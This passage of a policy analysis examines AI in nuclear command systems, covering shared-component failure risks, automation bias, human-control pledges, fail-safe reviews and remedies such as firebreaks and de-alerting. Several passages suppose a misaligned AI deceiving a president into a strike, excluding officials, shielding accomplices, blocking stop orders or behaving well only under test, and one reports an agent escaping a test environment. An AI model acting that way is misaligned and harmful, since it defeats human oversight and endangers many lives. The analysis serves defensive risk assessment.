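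Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon while it concentrated on AI for planning, intelligence, operations and office work. The military had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran.

The next table sets the public evidence beside the risk levels that Hays proposes. He calls the levels illustrative.

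| Use of AI | Public evidence | Hays's risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting repairs, monitoring equipment, training crews | Common outside nuclear forces; details inside them are not public | Low |
| Defending nuclear command networks | Under way | Not rated |
| Routing messages and sorting information for leaders | No confirmed use | Medium |
| Combining warning data | Officials are exploring it | High, if opaque models drive a decision to launch on warning |
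| Ordering or carrying out a strike | Officials rule it out | High |

The medium-risk uses deserve more attention than their label suggests. An AI that redirects messages around damaged links could accidentally leave important people out of a conference, which Hays describes as a partial, unofficial transfer of authority. A misaligned AI in the same role could choose whom to leave out without forging anything. Today's satellite contracts also affect what will be possible later, since the Space Force wants the new communications satellites to be ready for AI.

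### One component behind five barriers

Separate safeguards are strong because an intruder has to defeat all of them. Suppose five independent barriers stand between an intruder and a launch, and each fails one time in 100 (these numbers are invented). The chance that all five fail is one in 10 billion.

Now suppose modernization gives all five barriers a shared component, such as a program that manages user accounts, and anyone who controls it can defeat every barrier. If that component is compromised one time in 1,000, the total risk rises to about one in 1,000, ten million times higher than before. This is a common-cause failure, and it can happen even though each barrier still passes its own inspection.

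Making each barrier ten times less likely to fail would then barely reduce the risk. It would remain about one in 1,000, because the intruder could still use the shared component to get past all five. Limiting what the component can reach would help far more. If the intruder could use it to defeat only two of the barriers, the other three would still have to fail, and the total risk would drop to about one in 900 million.

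Engineers could instead try to make the shared component extremely reliable, but they could not prove that they had succeeded. To match the original figure, it would have to be compromised less than once in 10 billion cases. Confirming that by testing, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 30 billion trials without a failure.

The barriers were never completely independent. In 2010, one misplaced circuit card cut all five control centers of a Minuteman squadron off from their missiles. But the keys, codes, guards and devices inside a warhead came from different designers in different decades, and nobody could change all of them from one computer. Modern engineering, by contrast, favors shared software, shared cloud services and a few large suppliers, because these cost less and work together more easily.

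During the Cold War, one command judged whether an attack was under way and another carried out the response. According to Hays, this separation was meant to reduce the risk of an automatic or accidental launch. If both commands relied on the same AI model, the separation would provide much less protection.

### Updates and suppliers

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, published in July 2026, reports that weapon programs are making more use of modern software approaches, which generally means releasing small, frequent updates instead of one large delivery. This is an improvement for most equipment because engineers can fix a flaw in days. In nuclear command systems, however, each additional update gives someone another chance to introduce a flaw.

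If each update had a one in 10,000 chance of introducing a hidden weakness that an intruder could use, updating Sentinel every ten years over its planned fifty years would give a total chance of about 0.05 percent. Monthly updates would give about 6 percent. This comparison leaves out the old weaknesses that frequent updates can fix, which attackers would otherwise have years to find.

Updates would also make certification harder, especially if they install a new version of an AI model. Programmers can compare two versions of ordinary code line by line, but Lin explains that a machine-learning system's knowledge is spread over a vast set of numbers that people can't read as rules, so two versions may differ in ways that only testing would reveal.

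Hays lists supply-chain security among the problems that the old analog systems posed differently or not at all, though analog equipment had suppliers too. A misaligned AI that helped write code at a missile network's supplier might not need to break into the network.

### Operators who stop checking

People tend to defer to a computer that is usually right, a habit known as automation bias. Hays warns that human oversight often breaks down under time pressure or when a system is too complex to follow. He recommends displays that show leaders the trade-offs between several options, including diplomatic ones, instead of asking them to approve or reject a single recommendation.

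Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 drill for a real attack, because a realistic drill supplies the same data as a real attack. An AI could check the satellites directly, as the officers did, only if its designers gave it a separate connection to them.

If an AI filters out ordinary sensor errors before anyone sees them, officers will also get less practice at recognizing a false warning. Regular exercises without the AI would preserve some of this skill.

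### Faster warning, shorter decisions

Officials often justify using AI in nuclear command by saying it might save time. If it cut the assessment of a warning from three minutes to one, the president could have two more minutes to think. This benefit disappears if planners use the saved time to launch sooner, or if leaders come to expect an answer as fast as the machine works. Hays puts resilience ahead of speed for this reason, and warns that faster processing could bypass the second sensor needed to confirm a warning. He cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner, as an example of decisions made too fast.

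Some safeguards work partly by being slow. Hays regards the permissive action link as deliberate friction, which leaves time for a last human check before a weapon can be armed. An AI that sped up the release of codes would make authorized use more reliable but leave less time for that check.

Two countries could also leave each other less time to decide. Hays expects China and Russia to use more AI in their command systems, and fears that rival systems might react to each other in ways neither government understood. If an American program raised the alert level because of unusual Russian activity, and a Russian program responded to the higher alert, both governments might see a crisis that the programs had largely produced, though no known system does this today.

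### What newer equipment and AI could improve

Keeping the old equipment is also risky. Equipment faults caused the false warnings of June 1980 and the Wyoming outage. GAO reports that the Minuteman will be harder to maintain as it ages, and that the Air Force must manage its parts supply carefully to continue test flights for another two decades. General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called the current warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". Losing them in a war would leave a president with less evidence about whether an attack was real.

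AI could also help enforce the safeguards. The personnel reliability program's continuous reviews produce more information than supervisors can easily read, and Lin suggests that an AI could flag items of concern for people to review. It could also help confirm the identity of somebody who asks to enter a restricted area, for instance by recognizing their walk, which a thief with a stolen pass would find harder to imitate than a signature.

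Such a tool would still need careful human reviewers. Suppose 10,000 people have nuclear duties and ten of them pose a real danger. If the AI flags nine of the ten and 2 percent of everyone else, reviewers receive about 209 names, of which about 200 are false alarms. That is far better than watching 10,000 people equally closely, but tired reviewers might start to dismiss the flags. A misaligned AI in this job could also clear an accomplice or report the officers most likely to object to what it was doing.

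NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* is more optimistic about AI in communications and in advice to leaders, rating both uses as relatively low risk and probably stabilizing, though NTI wants more research first. It considers automated retaliation highly risky and wants governments to avoid it. The paper was published in 2021, before AI models could discuss a crisis fluently with an official.

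The specialists disagree most about using AI for advice. Hays puts AI support for crisis decisions in his highest risk category when leaders under time pressure treat the recommendations as authoritative. Lin thinks AI is better suited to tasks with measurable results than to recommending courses of action. Models have given inconsistent answers in simulated nuclear crises, which supports Hays and Lin.

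Lin offers six conditions that make a use of AI less risky:

- Mistakes would have small consequences.
- Companies already use AI for something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- They can compare it with a known right answer.
- The rest of the system works without the AI.
- Somebody can limit the damage if it fails.

Predicting when a pump will need replacing meets nearly all of these conditions, but judging whether a missile attack is under way meets very few. A mistake could be catastrophic, there is little time for review, and there has never been a real nuclear missile attack to learn from.

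Detecting intruders falls in between. Companies routinely use AI for this, and analysts can often investigate an alarm afterward. But a detector needs to see much of the network it protects, and operators may want it to block intruders automatically, since a person might respond too late. A detector with that power could also shut out legitimate users or let an intruder through.

The same AI detector could strengthen the five invented barriers or defeat them all, depending on its permissions. Suppose it stops nine out of ten intrusions that would otherwise get past all five. As a separate sixth barrier that can raise an alarm but cannot change the others, it reduces the risk from one in 10 billion to one in 100 billion. If it also has administrative control over the other five and is compromised one time in 1,000, the risk rises to about one in 1,000.

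## Do human-control pledges and fail-safe reviews protect against this?

Governments have responded to the use of AI around nuclear weapons mainly by promising that people will stay in control. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made such a statement, and the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists none from Israel or North Korea.

These promises bar governments from letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons, but a misaligned AI would act without that permission. They would protect against such an AI only if keeping them left people or hardware in place that could block it.

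### What the promises cover

Several of the pledges come from review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which normally take place every five years. The scope of each pledge depends on its wording.

| Commitment | What people must control |
|---|---|
| US, British and French paper for the NPT conference, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
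| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638 of the US defense act for fiscal 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions, through "positive human actions" |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Russian report to the 2026 conference | Nuclear weapons in general, with human judgment playing "a decisive role" |
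| French report to the 2026 conference | Refers back to the 2022 promise |

The 2022 wording is the broadest, because "informing" a decision could include interpreting sensor data and briefing the president, while Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. In section 1638, Congress stated as policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decisions. An inspector could check this principle more easily than a general promise of human control, for instance by asking whether a launch still needs somebody to turn a key.

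Governments have not agreed on what human control means. Since 2012 the Pentagon has distinguished a human "in the loop", who must authorize an action, from a human "on the loop", who can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. Su and colleagues point out that a government promising human control might mean either. Russia opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

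### The promises and the four outcomes

Human-control pledges are most useful against an unauthorized launch. If a government keeps officers in the launch process, an AI inside its networks still has to get past keys and crews. The pledges would also be hard to reconcile with the automated retaliation that some American writers have proposed. But officers were part of the process before anyone promised to keep them, so the pledges only preserve an existing barrier. The pledges make even less difference to detonation, which already depends on devices inside the weapon.

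If an AI deceived a president into ordering a strike, the order might not violate the Biden–Xi statement, because a person would have made the decision. The American, British and French promises also mention informing the decision, but an analyst who approved an AI's summary of the warning data might count as the human involved.

American practice suggests a loose reading of human-control pledges. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command said that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams", according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball. Two months later the administration promised to keep a human in the loop when informing the president. Both statements can be true only if a person still counts as in the loop while software does much of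 the interpreting.

Kimball also warned that faster operations could weaken oversight of nuclear plans as well as decisions. An AI that helped write the list of prepared strikes could limit the president's options without making the decision.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes as a minimum standard for control that leaders know when an AI has produced an assessment, can challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. This standard would help against a mistaken AI, but leaders facing a deceptive one would also need information that had not passed through it.

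The pledges hardly address an AI that disables weapons, because they concern decisions to use them. The 2026 US report does cover decisions to end nuclear use, so an AI that blocked an order to stop would defeat the report's purpose. Kimball called the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient" in the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (August 2026).

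### The US–China talks

When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also endorsed human control, but Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, found no provision for enforcement or verification. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

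Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. In the Chinese state news agency's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control.

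The two governments have not explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They would have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a person must do in them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research group, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

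The incident channel may be more useful against a misaligned AI than the human-control pledge. In September, US and Chinese security experts warned that an AI interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)). Using the channel to report quickly that an AI had escaped control might prevent retaliation for an attack nobody ordered.

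However, the government receiving the message might not believe it, because the sender might say the same thing even if it had ordered the attack. An AI might also block the channel or imitate the people using it. The European Leadership Network recommends testing hotlines regularly and including cyber disruption in crisis communication plans.

### How fail-safe reviews work

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic check of whether nuclear systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. The term comes from engineering. In 1958 the US Air Force used it for a procedure that let bombers take off on alert but barred them from continuing to their targets without a specific instruction.

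Only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive fail-safe reviews, according to Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*. It has carried out two, both ordered by Congress. In one, from 1990 to 1992, an independent commission examined both halves of the always/never rule: whether the command system could prevent unauthorized use and still deliver a valid order in time. At least one of its recommendations led to a physical safeguard, the coded control device that the Navy added to its Trident submarines in the late 1990s.

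Congress ordered the next review in section 1644 of the defense act for fiscal 2022, citing new threats from cyberattacks, space weapons and information warfare. The reviewers finished shortly before President Trump took office in January 2025. As of October 2025, the administration had said nothing publicly about the review or any plans to act on it, and Berghofer assumed that Congress had not yet received a briefing.

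The public therefore does not know whether the reviewers considered an AI acting against its operators. The reviewers also finished before NNSA and the Pentagon announced they were bringing commercial AI models onto classified networks.

NTI argued in September 2026 that every nuclear-armed state needs a new review that takes account of AI. It warned that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold. Those reviewers could assume that systems would behave largely as designed, human judgment would remain central and testers could validate new technology. NTI also doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI assessments to keep up with events.

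The Rome Declaration goes further than the governments' promises by covering the possibility that an AI might act as an intruder. It calls for reviews that make nuclear forces less vulnerable to "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI". More than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers, religious leaders and others adopted it in Rome on 16 July 2026, but they do not control nuclear forces, and no government has to follow it.

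### What a review could find

Reviewers could check which systems an AI can reach, whether someone could corrupt its data and whether operators can interrupt it. They could find a forgotten internet connection or a program with power over several safeguards. Tests can miss a model that misbehaves only when it detects a real opportunity, so a review would protect better by limiting a model's access than by certifying its intentions.

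Fail-safe reviews also happen too rarely. About thirty years passed between the two American ones. If the military replaced an AI model twice a year, even a review every five years would examine only one version in ten. Someone also has to act on the findings. The Wyoming outage of 2010 happened partly because the Air Force had not carried out simple recommendations from 1998.

Other countries vary in how much they publish about their safeguards. France describes its system of separate custody in its defense code and reports on it to Parliament. Britain has a little-known group that monitors the vulnerability of its nuclear forces, and a member of the House of Lords has asked whether the government plans a review like the American one. Berghofer wants France and Britain to share more, but is not certain that Russia or China would do the same.

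### Remedies, link by link

Governments could protect the order and launch links by keeping codes and launch controls off any network that an AI can reach. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* describes a proposal to physically separate launch systems from the networks that run analytical AI. Intelligence would reach command centers only through "data diodes", devices that let data pass in one direction, and human operators would handle the transfer. The article does not identify the experts behind the proposal.

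A one-way connection can carry false data as easily as true data. Officers in 1979 recognized a false attack by checking satellite data, so a command center that could only receive data would need another way to query its sources. Repairs and software updates would still have to cross the gap.

Firebreaks, which keep an AI from data and functions outside its authorized role, would protect against an AI insider. The European Leadership Network recommends several layers of them. It cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside computers, but stresses that this does not show an AI could penetrate nuclear command. The incident supports the case for firebreaks but also suggests that they can fail. Officials would also face constant pressure to widen an AI's access, because a tool that can read more data is usually more useful.

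Taking missiles off alert is the strongest protection against a faked attack tricking the president into launching. If missiles needed a day of preparation, the president would have to wait, and the deception would be exposed in that time. A promise to wait could have the same effect, but a frightened president could break it within minutes.

The objections resemble those to storing warheads separately. The missiles might not survive a real attack, and preparing them in a crisis could alarm an enemy. The extra steps would also give an AI trying to disable the arsenal more chances to interfere.

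Independent audits could cover every part of the system, including the suppliers who write the software. The European Leadership Network says AI developers must provide transparency, access for testing, and systems that people can monitor and halt. But a full list of weaknesses would help an intruder, so governments would keep the results secret, and outsiders could not tell whether anyone had fixed the problems. Few auditors are likely to understand both advanced AI and nuclear operations, and an AI that helped them might share the flaws of the system being audited.

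The Rome Declaration also calls for a treaty "prohibiting the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" into nuclear command and launch systems. A treaty could discourage governments from connecting AI to nuclear command out of fear of falling behind. But negotiators would first have to define "reckless", and compliance would be hard to verify, because satellite images can be used to count silos but can't show what software a command center is running.

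The politics are also difficult. The 2026 NPT conference ended without an agreed document. According to Pravda.Ru, which cites no source, no nuclear-armed state supported a December 2025 UN resolution calling for human control of nuclear command. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, and that China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing arsenals.

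*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, is somewhat more hopeful. It suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than agreements on other nuclear or AI issues, partly because concern about AI has already produced modest cooperation. The European Leadership Network proposes starting with voluntary steps, such as exchanging national rules on human control and giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. Governments could take these steps without revealing how their command systems work, so the steps would not show whether an AI could get into those systems.
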